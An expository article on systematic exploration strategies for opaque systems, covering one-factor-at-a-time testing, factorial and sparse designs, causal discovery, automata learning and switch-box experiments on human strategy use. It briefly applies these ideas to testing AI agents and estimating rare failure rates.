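# Systematic exploration strategies for learning the structure of opaque systems

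## Learning a system by changing its inputs

A system is opaque to a person who can see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. A heating controller with unmarked dials is opaque to the family that has just moved in, a chemical plant is opaque to a trainee at its control panel, and an AI model is opaque to nearly everyone who uses it. People who have no manual and can't look inside learn how such a system works by changing its inputs and watching the outputs. Their exploration strategy is how they choose which inputs to change, how many to change at once, and in what order. Psychologists have studied these strategies since the 1950s, at first in children's science experiments and later in computer simulations. The best-known strategy is to vary one input at a time.

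Setting an input oneself is an intervention, and it can reveal things that watching the input vary cannot. Suppose the previous owner of the house always turned two dials together. A year of records would not show which dial heats the rooms, but turning one dial alone might show it in an hour. Records can also be misleading. People turn the heating up when the house is cold, so high settings go with cold rooms, and a naive reader of the log would conclude that the dial cools the house. In a 2005 review of research on scientific reasoning, the psychologist Corinne Zimmerman calls covariation (the tendency of two events to occur together) a necessary but not sufficient sign of a cause. Even "necessary" is slightly too strong. A good thermostat makes the heater burn more fuel on cold days to keep the room at one temperature, so fuel use and room temperature look unrelated even though burning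 fuel heats the room. Someone who overrides the thermostat and doubles the fuel will soon see the temperature rise.

### An example with two inputs

Take a system with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, X and Y. It runs in steps, and two rules fix what happens at each step:

X after the step = X before + 2A

Y after the step = Y before + 3B − 1

The −1 is an autonomous change, meaning that an output changes without any input, as when a room cools or a plant grows. The person exploring the system sees only two sliders and two numbers, which start at X = 10 and Y = 20. Each of the three trials below starts where the last one ended.

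| Trial | A | B | X afterwards | Y afterwards | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 18 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 20 | 0 | +2 |

The first trial is a no-change trial, in which the explorer leaves every input at zero and watches what the system does by itself. Y drops by 1. In the second trial, X rises by 2, which must be an effect of A. Y drops by 1 again, just as it did with no input, so A has no effect on Y. In the third trial, Y rises by 2 despite its own drift of −1, so B must add 3 to Y.

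Y falls by 1 on its own, and an explorer who skips the no-change trial will attribute that fall to the inputs. If the explorer begins with A = 1, X will go from 10 to 12 and Y from 20 to 19, which suggests that A raises X and lowers Y. When the explorer then tests B, its effect will look like 2 when it is really 3. Doubling A would expose the error about A, because Y would still fall by 1 rather than 2, but only an explorer who already had doubts would think to check.

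Now suppose the explorer sets A = B = 1 every time. The outputs go to 12 and 22, then 14 and 24, then 16 and 26. Call the unknown effects of A and B on X *p* and *q*. Every trial gives the same equation, *p* + *q* = 2. The true values (*p* = 2, *q* = 0) satisfy it, but so do *p* = 0, *q* = 2 and *p* = 5, *q* = −3. Y is harder to work out because its drift is a third unknown. A and B are confounded, which means that they changed together and either could explain the result. The explorer could still change both inputs at once if their proportions varied. For example, A = 1 with B = 2, and then A = 2 with B = 1, would give two different equations for X, which can be solved for *p* and *q*.

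The three trials in the table do not show whether X and Y affect each other, and the reasoning so far has assumed that they do not. Heidelberg University's *The MicroDYN approach*, which describes a family of small simulated systems for psychological testing, counts the decisions that an explorer faces. A system with two inputs and three outputs has six possible effects of inputs on outputs, six of one output on another, and three possible autonomous changes. The explorer has to decide whether each effect exists and, if it does, find its direction and, if possible, its strength. By the same count, the example above has eight such decisions (four, two and two, in the same order). A different rule, in which Y loses a tenth of X at each step and B is worth 3.2, also fits all three rows of the table exactly. To rule it out, the explorer needs a second no-change trial, now that X has moved to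 12. Y will fall from 20 to 19 if the drift is constant, and to 18.8 if it depends on X.

### Knowing the structure and steering

A person can make a system do what they want without learning how it works. In the example, five steps with A = B = 1 take X from 10 to 20 and Y from 20 to 30, so someone who has only ever moved the two sliders together can hit those targets without knowing which slider does what. The same settings won't bring X to 20 while leaving Y at 20. Someone who knows the rules can do this by setting A to 1 and B to one third for five steps, because that value of B exactly cancels the drift.

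Schoppek and Fischer (2017), in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, distinguish structural knowledge from input-output knowledge. Structural knowledge is knowledge of the causal relations among a system's variables, while input-output knowledge is memory of particular settings and the responses they produced. Input-output knowledge can be enough to steer a system towards a familiar target, so successful steering is weak evidence that someone understands the system. Conversely, a person who knows all the causal relations can still fail by getting the arithmetic wrong when time is short.

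### The strategies

Varying one thing at a time, or VOTAT, means changing one input per test while holding the others fixed. Science educators call it the control-of-variables strategy. Its strictest form is isolated variation, in which the explorer holds all other inputs at zero or some other neutral value, as in trials 2 and 3 of the table. (Between those two trials both sliders moved, A down and B up. That does no harm, because each trial is there for comparison with the no-change trial and not with its neighbor.)

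In a looser form of VOTAT, the explorer leaves A at 1 and adds B. Outputs X and Y go from 12 and 18 to 14 and 20. X rises by 2, as it did with A alone, so B does not affect X. Y also rises by 2, whereas it fell by 1 with A alone, so B adds 3 to Y. Varying B in isolation gives the same answer, but here the explorer has to remember the previous trial and subtract its effect. Neither form reveals everything on its own, and isolated variation cannot show an effect that appears only when two inputs are on together.

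Change-all means changing every input at once, which makes it impossible to tell their effects apart. The run with A = B = 1 was an example.

Holding one thing at a time (HOTAT) means keeping one input fixed while changing the others. With two inputs this is the same as VOTAT, so the example needs a third input, C, which in fact has no effect. The explorer keeps A at 1 and changes B and C together from 0 to 1. X continues to rise by 2, which suggests that neither B nor C affects it (unless their effects cancel). Y had been falling by 1 and now rises by 2, so B, C or both must affect Y, but the trial doesn't show which. HOTAT can thus rule out effects of several inputs on an output in one test, but when there is an effect, it cannot identify which of the changed inputs caused it.

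Some psychologists call the no-change trial NOTAT, or non-interfering observation. In the similar PULSE strategy, as Schoppek and Fischer define it, the explorer sets one or more inputs above zero, returns them all to zero, and then watches the outputs. In the example, a pulse of A would raise X to 12, and X would stay there. In a system where the effect of A wears off, X would fall back.

### From the pendulum to the simulated system

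The study of these strategies goes back to the developmental psychologists Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget. Their 1958 book *The Growth of Logical Thinking* describes an experiment in which they gave children and adolescents a pendulum and asked what determines how fast it swings. The possible factors are the length of the string, the weight on the end, the height of release, and the force of the push, but only the length matters. To find that out, a child has to separate the length from the other three factors and rule those out, and ruling out a factor takes a controlled test just as confirming one does.

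The term VOTAT comes from *Sensible Reasoning* (1980), a study by the psychologist Judith Tschirgi. In one of its stories, a character bakes a cake with margarine, honey and wholewheat flour, and believes that the honey made it turn out well (or, in other versions, badly). Children in the second, fourth and sixth grades, as well as adults, chose among three ways for the character to prove it. The character could swap the honey for sugar and keep the rest (VOTAT), keep the honey and swap the margarine and flour (HOTAT), or swap everything (change-all). Zimmerman reports that people mostly picked VOTAT when the cake was bad (55% of choices) and HOTAT when it was good (54%). They were apparently trying to get rid of a bad result or keep a good one.

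Tschirgi regarded HOTAT as a logical mistake here, and Zimmerman describes VOTAT as the only one of the three choices that gives an unconfounded experiment. Lapidow and Walker (2022), in *Clarifying the Causal Logic of a Classic Control of Variables Task*, disagree. They read the character as believing both that the honey mattered and that the flour and the fat did not, and keeping the honey while changing the other two is a fair test of the second belief. They also point out that both tests introduce new ingredients. If the cake is still good without honey, perhaps honey never mattered, or perhaps sugar works just as well. The objection seems right, and it applies beyond cakes. A slider can be set to zero, but an ingredient usually has to be replaced with something that may have effects of its own.

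Research with computers began with very large systems. A microworld is a computer-simulated system that participants explore and control, and the most famous one, Dietrich Dörner's simulated town of Lohhausen, had nearly 2,000 variables. According to Heidelberg University's account, this size meant that researchers could not identify the best intervention or separate the effects of a participant's actions from changes that would have happened anyway. A test that took hours also amounted to a single long question. Meanwhile, Joachim Funke was building systems from linear equations like the two in the example above. In 2009, Samuel Greiff and Funke proposed MicroDYN, a set of such systems with up to about three inputs and three outputs, each of which a person could explore in a few minutes.

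*The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* (Molnár and Csapó, 2018) describes a task in which students find out how two cat foods, Miaow and Catnip, affect a cat's purring and activity. The names are meant to keep students from answering from prior knowledge. Each food has a slider that runs from −2 to +2 and a graph of its past settings. An Apply button advances the system and extends the graphs of the outputs, and a Reset button returns everything to the start. Students draw an arrow for each effect on a diagram of the variables below. They can run as many trials as they like within 180 seconds, but that time also includes the drawing.

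A second phase tests how well the student can control the system. The student gets the correct diagram, even if their own was wrong, and has 90 seconds and at most four presses of Apply to bring the outputs to given targets. This at least partly separates skill at control from skill at learning the structure, because a student who misread the structure can still score on control.

The sliders stay where they are until the student moves them or presses Reset, and this affects how people explore. The student whom Molnár and Csapó use as an illustration left both foods at zero for two steps, then gave the cat Miaow for two steps with no effect. When the student added Catnip without taking the Miaow away, both purring and activity began to climb. This is the looser form of VOTAT, and it takes the least effort with this interface.

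### An AI agent as an opaque system

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over several steps, using instructions, tools and sometimes memory. To arrange a trip, for example, it may search the web, compare prices, write to a hotel and report back. The user sees the request, the answer and usually some of the actions in between. The model produces those actions and the answer using billions of numbers set during training, which even the company that trained it cannot read as rules. The user may also be unable to see much else, such as instructions the developer placed before the user's own, or the full text of the model's intermediate reasoning.

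What a user or tester can change falls under six heads:

- the instructions, meaning the task itself and the rules for carrying it out;
- the wording, when the same request goes in with different phrasing, order or language;
- the tools, such as web search, access to files or the ability to run code;
- the context, which is all the other text in front of the model, including attached documents, worked examples and earlier messages;
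- the memory, meaning notes that the agent keeps from one session to the next;
- the situation that the task presents: who seems to be asking, what is at stake, whether the job looks like an exercise or like real work.

The strategies carry over to this list, with some adjustment. A tester can apply VOTAT by rerunning a task with new phrasing but the same tools, documents and memory. Isolated variation is harder to define because a request must have some wording, which can't be set to zero. The tester therefore has to pick a baseline, much as the baker has to pick a substitute for honey. For the no-change trial, the tester runs an identical request several times. A model's wording is usually partly random, so these repetitions show how much the output varies when the inputs stay the same.

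The six heads are also not as separate as sliders on a screen. Giving an agent a new tool normally adds a description of that tool to the text the model reads, so a tester who means to change only the tools has changed the context too. In the two-input example, everything the system carried from one step to the next was visible in X and Y. An agent that keeps notes its user does not see has a hidden state, which is stored information that affects its response but that the observer cannot see. Two trials with the same visible inputs may therefore start from different hidden states. Starting a new conversation is the nearest thing an agent has to a Reset button, but it does not always clear the notes.

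## How many tests are needed, in theory

An explorer with ten inputs may need four tests, eleven, or more than a thousand. The number depends on what the explorer can assume about the system: whether the effects of the inputs add up, how many inputs are likely to matter, whether the same test always gives the same result, and whether earlier tests affect later results. Varying one thing at a time (VOTAT) is as good as any other plan under some of these assumptions, but it is slow under others and finds nothing under a few.

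### Effects that add up

The easiest systems to learn are free of noise and linear, meaning that doubling an input doubles its effect and the effects of different inputs add up. For a system with one output, the rule at each step is

output = (1 − d) × previous output + w₁ × input 1 + w₂ × input 2 + …

Here d is the decay, the share of the output that disappears at each step if the explorer does nothing. Each w is a weight, the amount that setting an input to 1 adds to the output. The explorer wants to know d and all the weights.

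Suppose there are three inputs and the output stands at 80. Four trials are enough to find the four unknowns, which are d and the effect of each input. In the first trial, the explorer leaves every input at zero and the output drops to 40, so d is one half. In the next three, the explorer sets each input to 1 in turn, with the other two at zero, and the output goes to 26, then 13, then 4.5. Decay alone would have taken the output from 40 to 20, so input 1 added 6. Decay alone accounts for the fall from 26 to 13, so input 2 does nothing. Decay alone would then have taken the output from 13 to 6.5, so input 3 subtracted 2.

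One no-change trial plus one trial per input is thus enough, as long as the output does not start at zero. If it does, the output cannot show decay, because half of zero is still zero. The no-change trial then has to come after an input has raised the output, as in the PULSE strategy.

No other plan can work with fewer trials unless the explorer knows more about the system, because each trial yields one equation per output, and determining the unknowns requires at least as many equations as unknowns. Changing several inputs at once in varying proportions also works, but it saves no trials and makes the arithmetic harder. The same reasoning applies to the MicroDYN systems, where outputs can also drift and affect each other. With three inputs and three outputs, the rule for each output has three weights for the inputs, three for the previous values of the outputs, and one constant, so seven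 well-chosen trials are enough.

Extra knowledge can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the explorer knows that the three weights are whole numbers from 0 to 9, one trial with the inputs set to 1, 10 and 100 is enough to find them all. For example, if the output rises by 352 after allowing for decay, the weights must be 2, 5 and 3. This method is rarely practical because it needs an exact reading and sliders with an enormous range. Knowing that most of the inputs do nothing is more ordinary and can save nearly as many tests.

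### Few causes or many

Suppose one of 20 unlabeled switches in a fuse box controls the bedroom light. Someone looking for it could try the switches one at a time, or turn on ten at once and rule out half of them with one test. *Testing one or multiple* (Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue that the best strategy depends on sparsity. A system is sparse if few of the candidate inputs affect the outcome, and dense if most do.

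They compare strategies by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a test promises before anyone runs it:

EIG(s) = H(before) − Σ P(o | s) × H(after o)

In this formula, s is a setting of the switches and o is an outcome (light on or light off). The sum runs over both outcomes. H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the explorer is about which set of switches works:

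H = −Σ P(C) × log₂ P(C)

This sum runs over every set C that could be the set of working switches. If n sets are equally likely, H is log₂ n, which is 1 bit for two sets and 2 bits for four. The model assumes an OR rule, meaning any one working switch is enough to turn on the light. Each result therefore rules out the sets that don't fit it, and the remaining sets stay equally likely.

If a lamp has six switches, of which exactly one works, the explorer starts with log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Turning on one switch has a 1/6 chance of lighting the lamp, which would end the search, and a 5/6 chance of leaving five candidates and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The expected gain is 2.58 − (5/6 × 2.32) = 0.65 bits. Turning on three switches always leaves three candidates and 1.58 bits, for a gain of exactly 1 bit, which is the highest expected gain from any test with two outcomes.

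*Children Adapt Their Strategies to Causal Sparsity*, a study with the same kind of six-switch box, works with the two extreme cases, in which one switch works or five do. Applying the formula to the cases in between as well shows where the advantage changes hands:

| Working switches (of 6) | Gain from turning on 1 | Gain from turning on 2 | Gain from turning on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
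| 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

If five switches work, any two that the explorer turns on will include a working one, so the light will always come on and the explorer will learn nothing. The only useful plan is then to test switches one at a time, which is already the best first step when half of them work.

With one working switch among six, testing switches one at a time takes at most five tests, because the fifth shows which of the last two switches works. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 3.33 tests. Halving uses one test to narrow the six switches to three and a second to try one of those three. Two times out of three it needs a third test, so the average is 2.67. Coenen and colleagues call this saving of two thirds of a test modest, but the saving grows with the number of switches. With 20 switches the averages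 are 10.45 and 4.4, and with 1,000 they are about 500 and 10. For n switches, testing one at a time takes (n − 1)(n + 2) / 2n tests on average, which grows roughly in proportion to n, while the average for halving grows only with log₂ n.

In both examples the explorer knows how many switches work. If the explorer instead has only a rough estimate p of the probability that each switch works, independently of the rest, the light stays off with probability (1 − p)ᵏ when k switches are on. The most informative test uses the k that brings this probability closest to one half. For p = 0.1, k is about seven, and for p = 0.3 it is two. Once p exceeds about 0.38, turning on a single switch is the best first test. VOTAT therefore works well when someone picked the candidate inputs because each had a good chance of mattering, but poorly on a long list of unlikely candidates.

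Expected information gain looks only one test ahead. In an appendix, Coenen and colleagues work out what an explorer should do who plans the whole sequence, pays for each test, and wins a prize for the right answer. Exact halving turns out to be one of several equally good openings. With six switches, the explorer may start with two, three or four, and with 20 switches, any number from eight to twelve. Starting with two out of six leaves either two candidates, which take one more test, or four, which take two more, and the average is again 2.67. (People's choices shift with sparsity in the direction that the theory recommends, though many stick to single switches when halving would be quicker.)

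Tests with more than two outcomes can do better still. *Changing One Variable at a Time ... or Not* (Denker, 2015), a polemic against teaching VOTAT as the rule of science, cites the twelve-coin puzzle. One coin is either too light or too heavy, and the solver must find out which coin it is and which way it is off, using a balance that can tip left, tip right or stay level. There are 24 possible answers, and three weighings can produce 27 different sequences of results. Three weighings are in fact enough, but only if the solver weighs several coins at once and moves them around between weighings.

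### Causes that work only together

Ten on/off inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. An explorer who starts with everything off and turns on the inputs one at a time tests 11 of them. Whether these are enough depends on how the inputs combine.

Suppose a lamp has ten inputs and lights only when A and B are both on, which is an AND rule. If the explorer tests the all-off state and then turns on each input by itself, the lamp stays dark in all 11 tests. A broken lamp would give the same results, and repeating the tests would not change them. If the explorer instead starts with everything on and turns off each input by itself, the lamp goes out for A and for B but stays lit for the other eight. These 11 tests identify exactly which inputs the rule uses.

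With an OR rule, the reverse is true. Starting from all-off, turning on either A or B alone lights the lamp. Starting from all-on, turning off any one input leaves the lamp lit, because at least one of A and B is still on. The two cases mirror each other because a lamp that needs both A and B goes dark if either A or B is off.

| Rule for the lamp | Adding inputs singly to all-off | Removing inputs singly from all-on |
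|---|---|---|
| A or B | finds A and B | finds nothing |
| A and B | finds nothing | finds A and B |
| any two of A, B and C | finds nothing | finds nothing |

An explorer who doesn't know the type of rule can run both series, which takes 22 tests. The last row of the table shows that even this can fail. If any two of three causes are enough to produce the effect, neither series detects them, because one alone is too few and removing one still leaves two.

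Denker gives a more everyday example. A driver with four worn tires replaces one, and the car handles worse. The driver puts the old tire back, tries the new one in other positions, gets the same result every time, and concludes that new tires are no good. Four new tires would have made the car handle much better. The error again comes at least partly from the baseline. A driver who started with four new tires and swapped in an old one would have seen the handling get worse and drawn the right conclusion.

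Checking every pair of ten inputs takes 45 further tests, and every set of three another 120. Without any assumption about the rule, the explorer has to try all 1,024 settings, because any one of them could be an exception to the pattern the others follow. Few real systems are that irregular, and the practical question is which combinations to test. Coenen and colleagues concede that their analysis does not extend to combinations, which explorers eventually have to test if causes can interact. They also note that some inputs may prevent an effect. If one of the ten switches cuts off the lamp, an explorer who starts with every switch on will see no light. The explorer therefore has to hold the other inputs constant at a setting that neither causes nor blocks the outcome.

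### Noise

In a wheat field, the same treatment gives a different yield on every plot, so comparing two plots proves little and the explorer has to average over many. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who analyzed field trials at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, argued in the 1920s and in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) that varying one factor at a time is a poor way to use those plots.

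Suppose the factors are fertilizer, watering and seed variety, each with two levels. In a factorial design, the experimenter grows all eight combinations, one per plot. To find the effect of fertilizer, the experimenter subtracts the average yield of the four plots without it from the average of the four with it. Both groups contain the same mix of watering and seed variety, so those influences cancel. The experimenter then regroups the same eight plots by watering, and again by seed variety, to find the other two effects, so every plot is used in all three estimates.

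With VOTAT, each treated plot helps measure the effect of only one change. To compare four plots with four, the experimenter needs four baseline plots and four for each of the three changes, or 16 in all. The full factorial needs only 8 for the same precision. If the yield of one plot has variance σ², the difference between two averages of four has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2 in both designs. (VOTAT can reach the same precision with 15 plots, using six for the baseline and three for each change.) The factorial's advantage grows with the number of factors. With k factors, it needs 2ᵏ plots and the matching VOTAT design needs (k + 1) × 2ᵏ⁻¹, or (k + 1)/2 times as many.

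Factorial designs also expose interactions. If fertilizer works only on watered plots, the experimenter can see this by comparing its effect on the watered half with its effect on the dry half. Someone who looks only at the average effect across all plots will underestimate the benefit on watered plots by half and infer a benefit on dry plots where there is none.

A full factorial with ten factors needs 1,024 runs, which is usually too many to be practical, so statisticians use carefully chosen fractions. In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a design that handles up to 11 factors in 12 runs and estimates each effect by comparing six runs with the other six. VOTAT with ten factors takes 11 runs but compares single runs, so the variance of each estimated effect is 2σ², six times the σ²/3 of the Plackett–Burman design. However, in the Plackett–Burman design, interactions between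 some factors distort the estimated effects of others, so it works very well only if effects roughly add up.

Defenders of one-at-a-time testing reply that experimenters learn as they go. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel argued in *One-at-a-Time Plans* (1973) that someone who sees each result immediately can react to it, and that the extra precision of a factorial design helps little when effects are large compared with the noise. In *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement* (2006), Daniel Frey and Hungjen Wang analyzed a procedure in which an engineer changes one factor, keeps the change if the product improves, undoes it if not, and moves on to the next factor. They proved that this achieves a large part of the possible improvement if noise is small relative to the effects of single factors. It also beats the sparsest fractional designs when interactions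 are sizable, because the engineer tests each new change with the earlier improvements in place. The reply is a good one when the goal is to improve a product, but weaker when the goal is to learn how a system works, since the procedure can arrive at a good setting without showing why it is good.

When the outcome is a yes or a no, noise takes the form of a rate, and rates need surprisingly many runs. This matters for AI models, whose answers to the same request can differ from one run to the next. Suppose a model does something undesirable in 10% of runs under one condition and 20% under another. With 20 runs of each, the condition with the lower rate will produce at least as many cases as the other about a quarter of the time. The standard formula for the number of runs per condition is

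n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 10% and 20%, n comes to 199.

Comparing ten inputs with a common baseline in this way takes 11 × 199 = 2,189 runs. If only one of the ten matters, a factorial plan in which each input is on for half the runs could find it with about 400 runs. Each of the ten comparisons can also give a false alarm, and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them raises the number of runs needed per group from 199 to 338.

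Rare behavior is even harder to detect. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees zero cases in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In a system that handles a million requests a day, a rate just below 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day.

### Networks of causes

In the examples so far, the explorer knew which variables were inputs and which were outputs. A biologist studying a hundred genes does not know this, since any gene may affect any other. Even three variables can form 25 causal networks without loops. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, asked how many experiments it takes to find the right network.

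An experiment here means a series of runs in which the experimenter sets some variables at random and observes the rest. Setting a variable at random cuts it off from its usual causes, so if A and C still vary together when the experimenter sets A by coin toss, A must affect C. But the coin toss also hides whatever normally affects A.

Suppose that B affects A, and that both affect C. The experimenter first randomizes A. C responds, so A affects C. B does not respond, so either B affects A or the two are unconnected. The experimenter then randomizes B, and A responds, so B affects A. C also responds to B among runs with the same value of A, so B affects C directly.

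Every pair of variables therefore needs two tests. One must be directional, with exactly one of the pair randomized. The other can be a directional test the opposite way or an experiment that only observes both variables. An experiment that randomizes both gives no information about the link between them. If the experimenter can randomize only one variable at a time, N variables take N − 1 experiments in the worst case. Eberhardt and colleagues state that choosing each experiment based on the result of the last cannot reduce this number.

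If the experimenter can randomize many variables at once, far fewer experiments are needed. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) gives the exact number for N variables as log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1. That is 4 experiments for eight variables and 7 for 100, compared with 7 and 99 when randomizing one variable at a time. One design for eight variables numbers them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so every pair gets a directional test. However, variable 111 is randomized in all three experiments, which hides anything that affects it. A fourth experiment, in which the experimenter only observes, provides the missing information.

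If a separate coin toss decides whether each variable changes in a test, about half the variables change at once. Their effects are not confounded, as they would be if all the variables changed together, because any two variables go through all four combinations of changed and unchanged across the tests, as in a factorial design.

If the experimenter can randomize at most k of the N variables at a time, and k is less than half of N, the number of experiments needed is (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k. With 64 variables and at most eight at a time, that is 7 + 12 = 19 experiments, compared with 63 when only one variable can be randomized at a time and 7 when there is no limit. Existing records can also reduce the number. Eberhardt conjectured that, once observation has narrowed down the candidates, the worst case depends on the size of the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another,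 rather than on the total number of variables.

These counts understate the work involved, because each experiment also requires a lot of analysis. To infer a network from the results, the analyst has to check which variables are independent of each other, given various other variables. Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests*, point out that for most methods the number of checks can grow exponentially. Their own algorithm limits the growth to about the fifth power of the number of variables. This is a great improvement in theory, but doubling the number of variables can still multiply the checks by 32.

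The proofs also assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no exact cancellations, such as the one a good thermostat produces, and that the experimenter knows without error which variables are independent. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) criticizes the classical bounds for these assumptions and instead studies what share of the causal arrows will still point the wrong way if an experimenter randomizes single variables chosen at random. In dense random networks, the expected share shrinks towards zero as the network grows. For sparse networks, the paper gives only a constant upper bound. Single-variable experiments may thus leave fewer errors on average than the worst case suggests, which helps an experimenter who can accept some wrong arrows.

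### Hidden states

None of the strategies described so far work on a keypad lock with a four-digit code. Pressing each key once does nothing, and only one of the 10,000 possible codes opens the lock. The lock's response to a key depends on a hidden state, which is how much of the code the person has already entered correctly. A test of such a system is a sequence of inputs, and the order matters.

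The mathematician Edward Moore showed in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that no finite experiment can identify a machine of this kind if the explorer knows no upper limit on the machine's number of states. Suppose that the longest test in the experiment has 50 inputs and that some simple machine explains all the results. A second machine that behaves the same way, but counts its inputs and does something different at the 51st, would produce the same results. Longer tests do not help, because a machine with more states can count more inputs before it behaves differently.

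Theorists therefore prove weaker guarantees. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) describes the best-known one, which comes from the W-method, a way to derive a finite list of tests from a proposed model. If a machine has no more states than the model and passes every test, it must behave exactly like the model on every possible input. The explorer can allow for k extra states, but the tests must then include every sequence of k inputs. With ten inputs, allowing for four extra states multiplies the work by up to 10,000, which brings back the keypad problem.

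Building the model is easier. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced an algorithm called L* that learns any machine with finitely many states, with the help of an imaginary teacher. The learner can try any sequence of inputs and see the result. It can also show the teacher a complete model, and the teacher either confirms that it is right or supplies a sequence on which it fails.

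*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, lecture notes from Oxford, works through an example that amounts to a device with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp. The lamp is lit when b has been pressed 3, 7, 11 and so on times, and button a does nothing. The learner tries each button once from the starting state, sees no light, and proposes a one-state machine whose lamp is always dark. The teacher answers with the sequence bbb, which lights the lamp.

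The learner now looks for the point where the model went wrong. Pressing b twice from the start leaves the lamp dark, but pressing it twice after an earlier b lights the lamp. The device must therefore be in a different state after one b than at the start. The next model has two states, and b switches between them, but the lamp is still dark in both. The teacher offers bbb again. The learner finds that a single b lights the lamp after bb but not from the start, so there is a third state. Pressing b from this third state leads to a fourth, because the lamp is lit there and dark in the other three. The next b leads back to the start, and the model is complete.

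The learner asked the teacher to check three models. In general, it needs at most m such checks for a machine with m states, plus about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n trial sequences, where k is the number of inputs and n is the length of the teacher's longest counterexample. For the lamp, this upper limit is about 54. A machine with 100 states and ten inputs might take a little over 110,000 trials, which is a lot for a person but manageable for a program.

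L* requires a system that has a finite number of states, responds the same way every time, and returns to its starting state on command. The learner also has to know all the possible inputs. An AI agent whose wording varies randomly and whose notes carry over into new conversations fails at least two of these conditions.

The teacher is a bigger problem, since nobody who faces an opaque system has one. The learner can replace the teacher with a list of tests like that of the W-method, but the guarantee then depends on the learner's guess at the maximum number of hidden states. The learner can also try random sequences, but a model that correctly predicts all of 300 random sequences may still be wrong about 1% of sequences drawn the same way, and random sequences are likely to miss a secret code.

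Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, report that most of the interactions with a system go into this checking, and that learning a complete model of a large real system often takes more than a day. They speed up learning with knowledge that engineers usually already have. Their example is a simplified version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The possible inputs are hello, key exchange, data and close, and once the system has returned an error, it returns nothing else. A learner who knows this can end a test at the first error. One who also knows exactly which sequences lead to errors can drop six of the seven tests and run only hello followed by key exchange. On larger systems, strong knowledge of this kind made learning faster by orders of magnitude, and limited knowledge by about a factor of ten.

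## Laboratory experiments with switch boxes and causal puzzles

To judge how well people explore, psychologists need to know which test would have been best. They therefore use puzzles small enough for a computer to calculate the expected information gain of every possible test, most with between three and twenty parts. Experimenters often tell participants the possible answers in advance and usually reset the puzzle after each test. In the switch boxes, the same test always gives the same result. Explorers of real systems rarely get this much help, so they probably do worse than the people in these experiments.

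### One switch or several

In theory, people should test several switches at once when few of them work, and one at a time when most do. To test this, Coenen and colleagues built a wooden box with six switches and a yellow wheel. Any working switch could spin the wheel by itself. They told 15 volunteers that exactly one switch worked (the sparse version) and another 15 that exactly one was broken (the dense version), and asked each volunteer to find that switch. Volunteers began with six tokens worth 50 cents each, spent one on every test, and could cash in the rest only after identifying the switch correctly.

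In the dense version, 14 of the 15 tested one switch at a time. In the sparse version, only 4 did. Eight others tested half of the remaining candidates each time, and all 15 found the switch.

A second experiment put the box online, with 131 people and boards of 4, 6, 10 or 20 switches:

| Switches | Sparse, tested singly | Sparse, tested several | Dense, tested singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 15 of 17 |
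| 6 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 15 |
| 10 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 15 |
| 20 | 4 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

(The people missing from the table mixed their strategies or had none that the researchers could classify.)

With four switches, halving saves a quarter of a test on average, and most people did not do it. With 20 switches, it saves about six tests, and two thirds of people tested several switches at once. Some of them turned on fewer than half. Turning on 6 out of 20, for example, is still a good test because it rules out 8.4 switches on average, compared with 1.9 for a single switch.

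The dense version was much harder. People found the broken switch 43% of the time, whereas they found the working switch in the sparse version 76% of the time. On the dense boards with 20 switches, 13 of the 15 people who tested switches one at a time also paid for tests that could not give them new information, such as repeats.

Some people test switches one at a time even when that is slower, and Coenen and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why. In one, 57 people tested six switches without being told how many worked. On the first test, 58% turned on a single switch and 10% turned on three. Turning on one switch is the best first test if each switch is as likely to work as not, so this choice may not reflect habit.

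The other experiment is better evidence of a habit. In it, 37 people worked through five boards in a row, each with six switches, and were reminded before every board that only one switch worked. Of the 14 who began the first board with a single switch, only one had moved to halving by the fifth. Coenen and colleagues suggest that people test switches singly because schools teach VOTAT as the proper way to experiment, and because thinking about one switch at a time puts less strain on memory. They also suggest that people may expect from everyday life that more than one switch will work.

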